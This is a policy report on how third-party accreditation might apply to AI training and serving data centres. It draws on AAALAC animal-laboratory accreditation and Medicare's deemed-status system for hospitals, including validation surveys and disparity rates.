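# Third-Party Accreditation of AI Compute Facilities and Training Infrastructure

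## What it means to accredit a facility, and what an AI compute facility is

In third-party accreditation of AI compute facilities, an independent private body inspects the sites where companies train and run AI models, judges each site against a written standard shared across the sector, and grants, limits or withdraws a recognised status. Customers, insurers and governments can then rely on that status instead of sending their own inspectors. Hospitals, nuclear power stations and laboratories that keep animals have had such schemes for decades. AI does not seem to have one yet. Some organisations certify data centres for reliability and others have begun to audit AI developers, but neither kind of scheme seems to fully cover the sites where models are trained.

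An AI compute facility is a data centre, or part of one, whose specialised processors train AI models or run them to answer users' requests.

### Inspection, certification, audit opinion, accreditation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a common vocabulary for checking things against requirements, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Its umbrella term, "conformity assessment", means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, installation, person or organisation.

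Inspection means examining an object and determining whether it meets the requirements. An inspector can mostly tick off detailed requirements but has to use professional judgement for general ones. In a data centre, for example, an inspector can see whether a server hall has two locked doors but has to judge whether the operator adequately separates its administrators' powers.

Certification comes later in the sequence. Someone reviews the evidence, decides that the object meets the requirements and issues a statement saying so. The statement counts as certification only if a third party issues it. ISO/IEC require the third party to be independent of whoever provides the object and to have no interest in it as a user. An AI company that sends a team to inspect the data centre it rents is therefore a second party. A consultant who works under the data centre's control is still the first party.

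In accountancy, an audit opinion is the auditor's signed, reasoned conclusion on whether an organisation's assertions about itself hold in all material respects for a stated date or period. The auditor qualifies the opinion where they do not. The opinion applies to that date or period, whereas a certificate is a status the organisation keeps until it expires or the issuer withdraws it.

The term "accreditation" is used in different ways. In ISO/IEC usage, it means a third party's attestation that a body performing assessments is competent, impartial and consistent in the particular checks it carries out. In this sense, a factory is not accredited; a certifier certifies the factory, and an accreditation body accredits the certifier.

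For example, a company can organise its information security according to the standard ISO/IEC 27001, one of the examples in *What is certification?* (2021) by the IAF, then the world forum of accreditation bodies for certifiers. A commercial certifier audits the company and issues the certificate. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses the certifier and must itself follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and regional groups coordinate the visits, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* explains. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated is at the top of this system. It took over from the IAF and the corresponding body for laboratories on 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page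 of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

Hospitals use the word differently. An accredited American hospital is one that inspectors have visited and found up to standard, and no certifier need be involved. Laboratories that keep animals use the word the same way. Testing laboratories can fit both senses, because ISO counts testing as conformity assessment, so a testing laboratory accredited in ISO's sense is also accredited for its own benches and staff. This report uses the hospital sense, in which accreditation is a status of the facility, and calls the private body that grants it the *accreditor*.

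### The parties, and what the law does with their verdict

Accreditation requires someone to write a *practice standard*, the set of requirements that applies across the sector. The accreditor sends inspectors on a *site visit* to examine the facility, its records and its staff, then decides the facility's accreditation status. The facility gives the inspectors access and usually pays for accreditation. A relying party acts on the decision without having seen the evidence. For example, a customer may sign a contract, an insurer may set a premium, or an agency may leave the facility off its own inspection list. An *overseer*, public or private, approves the accreditors and checks their work.

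One organisation can play more than one of these roles. ISO/IEC allow a scheme owner to be an assessment body, a trade association or a government authority. But a body that both writes the standard and sells inspections has a commercial reason to avoid requirements that would drive its clients away. The vocabulary also distinguishes suspension, a temporary restriction that may apply to only part of what a certificate covers, from withdrawal, which cancels the certificate. This matters because an accreditor can plausibly suspend one server hall, but will hesitate to cancel the certificate for a whole site with thousands of customers.

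People designing new schemes tend to add the overseer last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI from the start. It would be a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, in ISO's sense of the word, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The proposal covers whole AI companies rather than sites, and nobody has implemented it, but its intended relying parties are much the same: users, policymakers, investors and insurers.

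Governments can treat a private verdict in three ways.

- They can stay out of it. The facility seeks accreditation because customers or peers expect it, and losing the status costs it business and reputation but breaks no law.
- They can accept the verdict in place of their own inspection. Accreditation stays voluntary, but a facility that holds it from an approved body counts as meeting the legal requirements. This is *deemed status*, and American hospitals are the standard case.
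- They can make a private body's approval compulsory, with no public inspection as an alternative, as European law does for makers of breast implants.

Actual schemes mix these elements. In a study of technology accreditation for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the firm PUBLIC describes an approach that combines, for example, verified self-assessment with formal accreditation by a third party. It also notes that regulators typically appoint any third party that does the assessing.

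The usual argument for having private auditors inspect facilities in place of a government, which Brundage and colleagues make, is that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The people who can tell a sound cluster configuration from a bad one mostly work in the industry already, at salaries an agency cannot match. A site visit to a data centre takes several specialists several days, and the number of sites grows faster than an agency's staff. A private committee can amend its standard in months, while a regulation might take years.

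An agency that relies on an accreditor sees the accreditor's conclusion but no longer sees the evidence behind it. It also loses some control over what the standard requires and how strictly inspectors interpret it. The accreditor can withdraw accreditation but cannot fine anyone or close a building, so enforcement still depends on the agency, which now knows less about the site. Over time, an agency that stops inspecting will also employ fewer people who can judge whether accreditors do it well. Governments can recover some of this knowledge and control by re-inspecting some accredited facilities and comparing the results. American health regulators call this a *validation survey*, and it is possible only as long as governments keep inspectors of their own.

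### What stands inside a compute facility

A trained AI model is, physically, a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*. Whoever copies the weights has the model.

Training produces a model's weights. The machines run batches of data through the model, measure the error in its output, calculate how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this many times, and large runs take weeks or months. In *serving*, also called inference, the machines load the finished weights and use them to answer requests.

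Training and serving make different demands on a site. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes training as work that reads data in large batches and moves enormous traffic between processors inside the facility. Serving involves handling many small requests from outside at once. A training site can therefore, in principle, block most outside connections, while a serving site must accept them to reach its customers. The distinction is not absolute, since some training uses live streams of data and one facility may do both jobs.

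Training also leaves copies of the model's weights in storage. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in clusters of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. Engineers therefore frequently save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and the training state from which they can resume. This matters to an inspector because the storage system may hold many copies of the weights, the thing most worth stealing, before anyone announces a finished model.

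Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for NIST, the American standards institute, which published it as a draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. They adapt an earlier NIST layout for scientific supercomputers and divide an AI data centre into four zones.

- The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processors are the familiar kind; Google and Amazon design their own. Very fast memory sits in the same package as the chip. One kind of network ties together the accelerators within a rack and another joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as a single machine.
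- The data storage zone keeps the training data, the weights and the checkpoints. Cheap bulk storage takes the raw text, images and video, and faster layers feed the accelerators. It also exchanges data with systems elsewhere, and sometimes models.
- The access zone is where users and administrators log in and where requests to a served model arrive. A gateway routes the requests to the right servers, filters them, limits their rate and counts usage. Separate transfer machines move large datasets in and out, and some high-security sites cap the rate at which anything can leave.
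- The management zone is where administrators configure and watch everything else, and where software assigns jobs to machines. It connects, over a network of its own, to a small controller on each server's motherboard that can restart the server or replace its firmware (the software beneath the operating system) whatever the operating system is doing.

These controllers, the firmware tools, and the software that distributes work across the cluster make up the *management plane*. Someone who controls it can bypass most of the protections in the other zones, so it is a natural place for an inspector to start.

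The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel effort, so an accreditor judging a whole facility would need much more than the four zones. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a single facility. In one of Guo and Tomlinson's examples, Microsoft links data centres in different places by dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together.

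Several companies may share responsibility for a site. For example, a property company might own the land, a finished building and a grid connection. An infrastructure company, the *operator*, leases the building, fills it with accelerators and runs it. A software firm, the *tenant*, rents a few thousand of the accelerators and serves a chatbot on them. An AI laboratory owns the chatbot's model and has licensed the weights to the software firm.

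An inspector has to ask the property company who can get through the fence, the operator who can reach the management controllers, the software firm for the logs of users' requests, and the laboratory how many copies of the weights should exist. None of them can answer for the whole facility, and some have reasons to withhold information from the others. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma", in which users want their data private from everyone, model owners fear for their weights, and operators have to worry about malicious code from their own tenants. A separate landlord adds a fourth party to the dilemma.

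### Certificates that already exist for data centres

As of late 2026, no accreditation programme specific to AI training facilities is publicly known, though one could exist out of public view or in a country whose trade press is little read in English. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that established standards, guidelines and best practices for the security of AI data centres are lacking, which leaves an accreditor without a practice standard to inspect against.

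Existing schemes can superficially resemble such a programme. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) certifies data centres at four rated levels of reliability, and reports over 1,000 certifications in more than 800 data centres across more than 60 countries. It is now writing an AI addendum to the underlying standard, which covers cabling, cooling and electrical systems, and plans to publish the addendum in mid-2027.

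The phrase "certified AI data center" also appears in Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* (2026), about a 100-megawatt site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The certificate covers the design documents and gives assurance that the completed building can reach the intended resilience. It does not cover who may copy a checkpoint or what anyone trains there. The data centre mark from BSI (2026), the British standards body, has a wider scope, covering availability and protection, business continuity, energy, water and carbon, but it is also a mark for data centres in general.

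Two other schemes assess components but not the sites where they are installed. International Business Times' *Nvidia Launches DSX Ready Certification Program* reports that Nvidia began qualifying batteries and cooling units for AI data centres in September 2026. Battery makers submit test data for Nvidia to review, while makers of cooling units run a self-qualification suite. Nvidia warns that neither process replaces engineering checks at the site. Nvidia also sells the chips that this equipment powers and cools, so it is not a typical third party. In China, two state evaluation centres published a list in May 2026 of nine domestic AI chips that had passed a national security and reliability assessment, according to DigiTimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). That assessment covers which chips a buyer may put into a facility, but not how the operator runs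 them.

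## Animal laboratories: AAALAC International

AAALAC International is a private, non-profit accreditor of institutions that keep animals for research, testing or teaching. It dates from 1965 and accredits more than 1,100 programmes run by universities, drug companies, hospitals and government agencies in 52 countries, according to AAALAC International's *FAQs* (2026). Institutions join voluntarily, and pay an application fee and then an annual fee that rises with the size of the facility. Most inspectors are volunteers from the same field as the institutions they inspect. They judge a whole working site, including the building, the staff and their routines, and an accreditor of compute facilities would have a similar job.

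AAALAC accredits what it calls an "animal care and use program". AAALAC International's *Rules of Accreditation* (2026) requires a programme to have a senior official who coordinates resources, a committee that approves and monitors all work with animals, an attending veterinarian, staff training and suitable premises. A new applicant must have all this running before AAALAC will visit. Helen Diggs of AAALAC explained in a seminar with Jane Na of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that one animal is enough, but that AAALAC cannot inspect an empty facility. She recalled inspecting one that had only three pigs (Na and Diggs, 2021, *What Every IACUC Should Know About AAALAC International*). A data-centre accreditor with this rule would have to wait until the machines were running, whereas Uptime Institute could certify the Ajman site from its design documents.

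### The three-year cycle

The institution first writes a Program Description, a detailed account and self-assessment of everything it does with animals. The University of Maryland spends about six months writing its description, and the most recent one ran to over 800 pages (*2026 AAALAC Site Visit Information*, 2026). Program Descriptions also include measurements. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, has to supply airflow, humidity and temperature data less than 12 months old (*AAALAC Site Visit*).

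The Program Description may also have to cover premises that someone else runs, because AAALAC's coverage depends on who owns the animals. If a university keeps its own mice at a contractor's site, the contract must let AAALAC's visitors in, unless the contractor has its own accreditation. If the university owns only the data from a study, AAALAC does not visit the contractor. A compute scheme would need a similar rule. If coverage depended on who owns the weights, inspectors would visit every rented server hall that holds a copy.

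A current or former member of AAALAC's Council on Accreditation leads the first site visit, accompanied by at least one "Ad Hoc Visitor" from a pool of several hundred. Everyone in the pool has at least four years' training or experience in the care or use of research animals, and Council members usually come from it too. AAALAC excludes anyone who has worked for the institution or its parent body in the past ten years, or for another organisation with a financial interest in the result.

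AAALAC International's *Rules of Accreditation* (2022) also excluded employees of direct commercial competitors. The 2026 rules no longer mention competitors, although some might still count as having a financial interest. Peer review is prone to such conflicts of interest because the people who best understand a facility often work for its competitors. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, where only a few companies run very large training clusters.

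A visit to a large campus takes several days. The University of Michigan scheduled one for 8 to 11 June 2026 and told staff to expect visitors in all animal housing and many laboratories (*AAALAC Site Visit Dates Confirmed*). At Maryland, three or four reviewers first go through the Program Description page by page with staff in an online meeting. On site, they visit all the animal facilities, talk to investigators, staff and students, and read study protocols, veterinary records and committee minutes. They also check whether researchers are doing what the committee approved.

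AAALAC will not accredit an institution that it cannot thoroughly evaluate, and its visitors can ask to enter every animal room. The 2022 rules let AAALAC and the institution agree that visitors would stay out of certain areas, such as those they could see into from outside. The 2026 rules do not include this exception.

At the closing briefing, the team leader tells the institution's managers the visitors' provisional findings. The institution can start correcting problems immediately and send the team leader proof of the corrections before the Council meets.

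AAALAC's criticisms are either mandatory items, which are serious deviations that the institution must correct to get or keep full accreditation, or suggestions for improvement, which are optional. Ignoring a suggestion does not automatically make it a mandatory item at the next visit. The Council meets three times a year to decide on institutions' accreditation status. Several members read each site visit report before the full Council considers it, and the Council can retract a finding it thinks the standards do not support.

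AAALAC International's *Categories of Accreditation* sets out the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Who can receive it | Accredited? | Time to correct mandatory items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full accreditation | New and existing participants | Yes | None outstanding |
| Conditional accreditation | New and existing participants | Yes | At the Council's discretion |
| Provisional status | New applicants | No | Up to 24 months |
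| Probation | Existing participants | Yes | Up to 12 months |
| Accreditation withheld | New applicants | No | Not applicable |
| Accreditation revoked | Existing participants | No | Not applicable |

An institution on probation is still accredited, and AAALAC tells only the institution about the probation. The entire process is confidential unless the institution chooses to share its reports. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to show problems to AAALAC's site visitors, but a research partner who checks only whether a laboratory is accredited cannot tell a clean record from a serious unresolved fault.

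While an institution is on probation or awaiting a decision, AAALAC does not let it reorganise to remove deficient facilities from the evaluation. The institution can exclude them only by permanently ending their use for animals. A compute scheme would need this rule even more, since an operator can move a workload to another data hall much faster than a laboratory can move an animal colony.

Visitors return at least every three years. In between, the institution files an annual report on changes to its key staff and premises, and on what it has done about AAALAC's suggestions.

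Until recently, an accredited institution also had to report significant adverse events promptly. AAALAC International's *For members of the public* (2022) includes unexpected animal deaths among these events. AAALAC's current guidance requires an institution to report only events that may bring outside investigation, legal action or media attention. The institution must still investigate other adverse events and keep records for the next visit.

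AAALAC maintains that this does not lower its standards. But it may now learn of a death up to three years late, and the risk of exposure, rather than the severity of the harm, triggers a report. The summary of the 2026 rules that AAALAC International (2026) prepared with ChatGPT's assistance includes the heading "Additional Reporting Expectations" but does not mention the narrowing.

AAALAC has also introduced random visits between the regular ones. Each year it will select about 1% of accredited institutions, or roughly a dozen. Two visitors will spend four to six hours on one part of the programme, such as veterinary care, after two to three weeks' notice. Their findings can lead to probation. An institution's chance of selection over a three-year cycle is only about 3%, so AAALAC may learn something from these visits about its accredited institutions as a group, but the visits probably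 will not do much to make any particular institution more careful.

### Standards that leave room for judgement

AAALAC is best known for applying the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, which comes from the US National Research Council and was last revised in 2011. According to OLAW, the NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, institutions under US Public Health Service policy must base their programmes on the *Guide* whether or not they have AAALAC accreditation.

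For years AAALAC called the *Guide* one of its three "Primary Standards", along with an American guide to farm animals in research and a Council of Europe convention. It retired that label effective 1 August 2026, explaining that its Council had always applied the most rigorous of the standards relevant to an institution, including local law (AAALAC International, 2026).

AAALAC writes some requirements of its own. AAALAC International's *Overview* describes its Position Statements as "supplemental requirements and recommendations", and AAALAC International's *Guidance Statements* (2026) uses almost the same words for a newer series. These can lead to a mandatory finding even where the *Guide* has no "must". Diggs gave the example of a laboratory that houses social animals alone by default. AAALAC went beyond the *Guide* here, despite its commercial interest in keeping requirements easy.

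Most of these standards are *performance standards*, which define the result an institution must achieve, such as healthy animals, and let it choose the method. AAALAC therefore has no design checklist for people building a new animal facility. For cage washing, AAALAC's visitors look for a method of checking that the cages come out clean, whereas a prescriptive rule might specify the water temperature. Diggs listed the lack of such a check as a typical suggestion for improvement.

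This leaves a lot to the inspector's judgment. For farm animals in agricultural settings, AAALAC expects housing and care to match those on "a high-quality, well-managed farm". Only someone who knows such farms can apply that test, which is a strong reason to use peers as inspectors. The flexibility also lets AAALAC use the same general approach for fish, pigs and monkeys, and in dozens of countries.

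The disadvantage is that two teams could reach different conclusions about the same room, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was right. Diggs acknowledged that some people think AAALAC over-interprets standards. A standing committee of the Council reviews findings that are found inconsistent with the standards and advises visitors on handling similar cases.

A performance standard for a compute facility might require that no single administrator be able to copy the weights unnoticed. Such a requirement could outlast several generations of hardware, while a list of approved equipment would soon be out of date. But the site visitors would need to include engineers who could work out how an administrator might get around the controls.

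### How US agencies use the status

Institutions that receive animal research funding from Public Health Service agencies such as the NIH must file an Animal Welfare Assurance with OLAW. It describes their programme and puts them in one of two categories. Category 1 is for institutions whose whole programme is accredited, and AAALAC is the only accreditor that the policy recognises. All other institutions are in Category 2, including any with even one unaccredited satellite facility.

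Na and Diggs explain that the practical difference between the two categories is small. An institution in Category 2 must attach the report of its latest half-yearly self-evaluation, while one in Category 1 sends it only on request. Accreditation falls well short of deemed status, because institutions in both categories remain under OLAW's oversight and must meet the same policy. Accreditation may matter more to other funders. Maryland tells its researchers that they need it to apply for some grants, including those from the Veterans Administration.

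The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) went further in February 2019, when it ordered partial, "focused" inspections of accredited facilities in place of full ones, according to *USDA now only partially inspects some animal labs* (Grimm, 2021). The USDA enforces the Animal Welfare Act, the federal law on the treatment of research animals, and must inspect research facilities every year. It had not announced the change, which came to light in May 2021 through a public records request by Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic, according to The Scientist's *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs*.

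The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Challenging the USDA's Secret Policy on Laboratory Inspections* quotes a USDA spokesperson as saying that accredited facilities generally had better compliance records, so the department could spend less on them. The department was short of staff. The number of facilities under the Act has doubled since 2018 while the number of inspectors has fallen to 77, according to figures from *Science* that the American Anti-Vivisection Society passed on to its supporters.

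But AAALAC does not send the USDA the results of its site visits. According to Harvard Law School, the Harvard clinic found that inspectors were not allowed to ask for proof that a facility's accreditation was current, and that laboratories on probation also got the lighter inspection. The department therefore collected less evidence of its own without receiving AAALAC's, and could not be sure that a facility still had the status that justified the lighter inspection. An agency could avoid the worst of these problems by inspecting less only when it has access to the accreditor's findings.

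Two campaign groups, Rise for Animals and the Animal Legal Defense Fund, sued the USDA. A district court dismissed the case because the groups lacked standing, without deciding whether the policy was lawful. The groups appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2025) noted that the Act requires inspections but does not define "inspect".

It is unclear whether the practice continues. Casemine's legal commentary on the appeal, *Rise for Animals v. Washington*, describes it in the present tense as a system of abbreviated, rotating inspections. *AWA Inspection and Annual Reports*, from the USDA's animal health agency (APHIS), describes routine inspections that cover premises, records, husbandry and veterinary care, and associates focused inspections with complaints and unlicensed activity.

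### Do accredited laboratories comply better?

AAALAC International (2026) reports that about 98% of participating institutions keep full accreditation, and offers the figure as evidence that deficiencies are declining. A good scheme could produce such a high rate, because participants volunteer, have passed before, and spend months preparing, but so could a lenient scheme in which inspectors rarely fail their professional peers.

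The 98% figure also leaves out problems that institutions fix before the Council decides. Diggs reported that institutions resolve 86% of findings through correspondence after the visit, while 11% go into the Council's letter as suggestions and 3% as mandatory items. (Her wording is ambiguous, but these are probably shares of all findings, since they add up to 100%.) A laboratory where visitors found several serious faults can therefore have full accreditation a few months later. The fixes are good for the animals, but they make the 98% figure weak evidence of conditions on an ordinary day.

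If the 98% is a snapshot, it also understates how many institutions fall below full accreditation over time. If 2% are below it at any given time and each stays there for a year, about 6% would pass through a lower status in each three-year cycle. If each stayed for six months, the figure would be about 12%.

To distinguish a good scheme from a lenient one, someone other than the accreditor would have to inspect the same laboratories, as American health regulators do with validation surveys of hospitals. The USDA's inspection reports are the nearest equivalent, but they are an imperfect check, partly because they leave out much of what AAALAC examines. Diggs noted that a small biotechnology company with only mice may have no reason to register with the USDA, although it can seek accreditation.

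Critics of AAALAC have used these reports to argue that accredited laboratories do worse. Harvard Law School cites a 2014 study that found accredited facilities had significantly more violations of the Act on average, including inadequate veterinary care. According to the American Anti-Vivisection Society, a later analysis by Rise for Animals, covered in *Science*, found that accredited facilities made up 42% of those inspected but 73% of those cited for the most serious kinds of violation. By these figures, an accredited facility was almost four times as likely to receive such a citation as an unaccredited one.

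That ratio does not show that accreditation makes laboratories worse. Large research universities and drug companies have more opportunities to break the rules than small colleges because they have many more animals, rooms and procedures. If they are also more likely to seek accreditation, accredited sites would have more violations even if AAALAC did its job well. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the number and species of animals. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, was also suing the USDA over its reliance on AAALAC.

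Partial inspections probably bias the data the other way, though. They should find fewer violations, so any data from after February 2019 may understate the problems at accredited facilities. Overall, the evidence is too weak to show whether accreditation improves compliance, but it does cast doubt on the USDA's reason for inspecting accredited facilities less. An agency deciding how thoroughly to inspect a site should care about the total number of violations it is likely to find there, even if the site has more only because it is large.

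Critics also point to Envigo, a company that bred beagles for research. In 2022 a federal court approved the removal of about 4,000 dogs from its site in Virginia, after government inspectors found serious welfare violations there. The American Anti-Vivisection Society claims that AAALAC had accredited Envigo. In a public statement in June 2022, AAALAC named no facility but stressed that it investigates deficiencies and has revoked accreditation from institutions that failed to correct them. If the society is right, AAALAC's visitors may have missed the problems, or they may have found them and given Envigo time to correct them. AAALAC's confidentiality rules make it very hard for an outsider to find out which.

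## Hospitals and clinical laboratories: private inspection that the US government accepts

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, pays hospitals only if they meet its health and safety requirements, the *conditions of participation*. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or through accreditation by a private body approved by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

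Most hospitals choose accreditation, which gives them deemed status and spares them routine visits by state inspectors. In the fiscal year ending September 2021, 3,503 of Medicare's 4,272 general hospitals (82%) had deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission covered 2,922 hospitals, and its three competitors together covered fewer than 600. Private accreditors also cover hospices, surgery centres and other facilities, but state agencies inspect about two-thirds of all facilities that could choose either route.

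CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to a new facility's first inspection if a private accreditor could do it instead, so a new facility that wants Medicare payments soon has a good reason to pay an accreditor.

### How a private verdict becomes a federal one

1. The accreditor applies to CMS separately for each type of facility. It submits a table that sets its own requirements beside each Medicare condition, along with its inspection procedures, its inspectors' qualifications and its accounts.
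2. CMS checks that the accreditor's standards meet or exceed the conditions, and that its inspections are comparable to those of state agencies. CMS staff watch some inspections, visit the accreditor's offices, read its reports and complaint files, and interview its employees.
3. CMS announces the application and takes public comments for at least 30 days. It has 210 days from receiving a complete application to decide.
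4. Approval lasts up to six years, and usually four for a first application. The accreditor needs CMS's permission before it changes its standards or procedures.
5. The accreditor inspects each hospital without notice, at least once every 36 months, and decides whether to accredit it. Legally, its decision is a recommendation to CMS, which then certifies the hospital.

Inspectors grade a deficiency as *standard-level* if the hospital fails to meet part of a condition, and as *condition-level* if the failure is serious enough to endanger patients or limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care. An accreditor that finds a condition-level deficiency on a first inspection must refuse accreditation until the hospital corrects it and passes another inspection. CMS has found that accreditors graded some deficiencies lower than the evidence in their own reports supported.

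CMS also gets information from accreditors that the US Department of Agriculture does not get from AAALAC. Accreditors must give CMS their inspection reports on request and report any immediate danger to patients within two business days. Under rules that take effect in June 2027, they will have three business days to report that they have revoked or changed a facility's accreditation.

CMS almost never refuses an accreditor, even though its approval process looks demanding. Between 2011 and 2021 it approved ten new accreditation programmes and renewed approvals 43 times. It denied no application and put no accreditor on conditional approval, although four applicants withdrew and eight applications were incomplete. Some weak applicants probably gave up before CMS could refuse them. But CMS's threat to refuse renewal is not very credible for the Joint Commission, because nearly 3,000 hospitals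 would then need another inspector.

Until July 2010, the Joint Commission's hospital programme did not need CMS's approval, because statute gave it its status directly. Any government that lets one accreditor cover most of a sector would have the same problem, and a scheme for compute facilities could easily start with only one accreditor.

### Laboratories and samples with known answers

Clinical laboratories come under a different law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A laboratory that performs certain tests on human specimens for health purposes must meet federal requirements and hold a certificate. CMS has approved seven private accreditors for laboratories, including the Joint Commission and the College of American Pathologists, a professional body for doctors who specialise in laboratory diagnosis. CMS must check these accreditors' work too and report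 the results to Congress every year.

Laboratories also undergo *proficiency testing*, in which a tester sends a laboratory samples whose true values the tester knows, then compares the laboratory's results with those values. An inspector who looks at how a laboratory calibrates its machines and trains its staff has to infer that its results are right. Proficiency testing measures the results directly, and two testers should reach the same conclusion about the same laboratory.

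The method covers only the analyses that the tester chooses, and staff who recognise a test sample may handle it more carefully than a patient's. It also requires a task with a known right answer, which most hospital work lacks.

Some of a compute facility's work can be tested directly. For example, a tester could plant a dummy file that looks like model weights, try to copy it out of the facility, and see whether the operator notices. A site visit that included such tests would depend less on the inspectors' opinions.

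### Validation surveys and the disparity rate

Congress has required checks on the Joint Commission's hospital inspections since 1972. For decades the main check was a second full inspection by state inspectors, who went to a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings. In fiscal 2019 it did this for 99 general hospitals, about 3% of those with deemed status.

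CMS counted a miss when state inspectors found a condition-level deficiency and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. The *disparity rate* is the share of validation surveys that found at least one miss. In fiscal 2019, accreditors had missed at least one condition-level deficiency at 42 of the 99 hospitals, a rate of 42%.

The table below shows the fiscal 2019 results for all six types of facility in the sample. The last column, which is not a CMS measure, divides the number of inspections with a miss by the number in which the state found anything serious.

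| Facility type | Validation surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of facilities with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
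| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Where the state found serious deficiencies, accreditors had missed at least one about as often at home health agencies as at hospitals. The disparity rate for home health agencies is about a fifth of the rate for hospitals, almost entirely because the state found fewer serious deficiencies at home health agencies.

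The disparity rate is a reasonable estimate of how likely an accredited facility is to have a serious problem that its accreditor did not report, which a patient or insurer may want to know. The last column is more useful for judging the accreditor's inspectors, although the numbers for hospices and home health agencies are very small.

The latest figures are also old: in fiscal 2020, the rate for general hospitals was 45%, or 18 of 40. With samples this small, the rise from 42% could easily be chance. CMS suspended the surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and carried out none in fiscal 2021. It has promised that its next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

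CMS warns that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor performed badly. One of its reasons, that smaller samples may produce higher rates, is weak. CMS points out that 12 misses in 38 inspections is a higher rate than 12 in 77, but an accreditor of the same quality should have about half as many misses in half as many inspections. A smaller sample makes the rate less reliable but doesn't tend to raise it.

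A better objection is that the two inspections happen at different times, but this can't explain most of the 42%. CMS assumes that anything serious the state finds was already there when the accreditor visited, up to 60 days earlier. That is doubtful for badly kept patient records but much more plausible for a building, since a hospital is unlikely to have lost its fire barriers in two months. CMS reports that deficiencies in the physical environment, which includes fire safety, have historically been the main reason for serious findings. It attributes the low rates at hospices and home health agencies mainly to their not having to meet the physical environment conditions.

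The disparity rate also relies on the state inspectors being right. If they are stricter than the conditions require, or inconsistent, some of the "misses" are disagreements between two sets of inspectors. CMS could have estimated how many by sending two state teams to the same hospitals and seeing how often they disagreed. The 42% figure probably overstates accreditors' errors, but without that comparison it's hard to say by how much.

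The rate is weak evidence of whether accreditation makes patients safer. Comparing death rates at accredited and state-inspected hospitals would not settle that question by itself. Only a third of critical access hospitals have deemed status, compared with 82% of general hospitals, so the two groups differ in size, location and probably the kinds of patients they treat.

If the state found a condition-level deficiency during a validation survey, CMS removed the hospital's deemed status and put the hospital under state oversight until it complied. If the hospital took too long, CMS could remove it from Medicare.

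The states had inspectors who could check the accreditors because they were still inspecting unaccredited facilities. A government that relied on private accreditors for compute facilities from the start would have to hire inspectors just for these checks and give them enough sites of their own to keep up their skills.

### Watching the inspectors instead

Under a final rule of 16 June 2026, which takes effect a year later, CMS will replace the second inspection with *direct observation*, in which state or federal inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and judge how it works. CMS had proposed in 2024 to use both methods. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (CMS, 2026) explains that the agency dropped the second inspection after most of those who commented on the subject asked it to. They objected to the time lag, the burden on hospitals of two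 full inspections within 60 days, and the shortage of government inspectors.

A *process disparity rate* will replace the old measure. Observers count how many Medicare conditions the accreditor's team should have examined and how many it did. If the team examined 75 out of 100, the rate is 25%. CMS then averages the rates from all observed inspections in an accreditor's programme. An accreditor that does worse than a threshold, which CMS has not yet announced, must submit a plan of correction within ten business days, and CMS can publish the plan.

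CMS tested direct observation on 30 inspections in 2018 and 2019. The average process disparity rate at 11 hospitals was 10%, although CMS cautions against drawing conclusions from so few hospitals. The observers' comments are more informative. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable whatever they found. Some worked through yes-or-no questions where a state inspector would have investigated further, so they could miss subtle but systemic problems. The accreditors' inspectors may also have accepted staff's word that a hospital complied, without checking records or watching the work.

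An accreditor could have all these faults and still get a good score, because the process disparity rate measures whether inspectors examined each condition, not whether they found the problems. Much will depend on how strictly observers judge whether a condition was examined. Observers can dispute the accreditor's findings, and CMS can act on deficiencies found during an observed inspection. But the government will no longer routinely send its own inspectors to independently assess a sample of accredited hospitals. The old rate of 42% and the new rate of 10% measure different things, so the change is not evidence of improvement.

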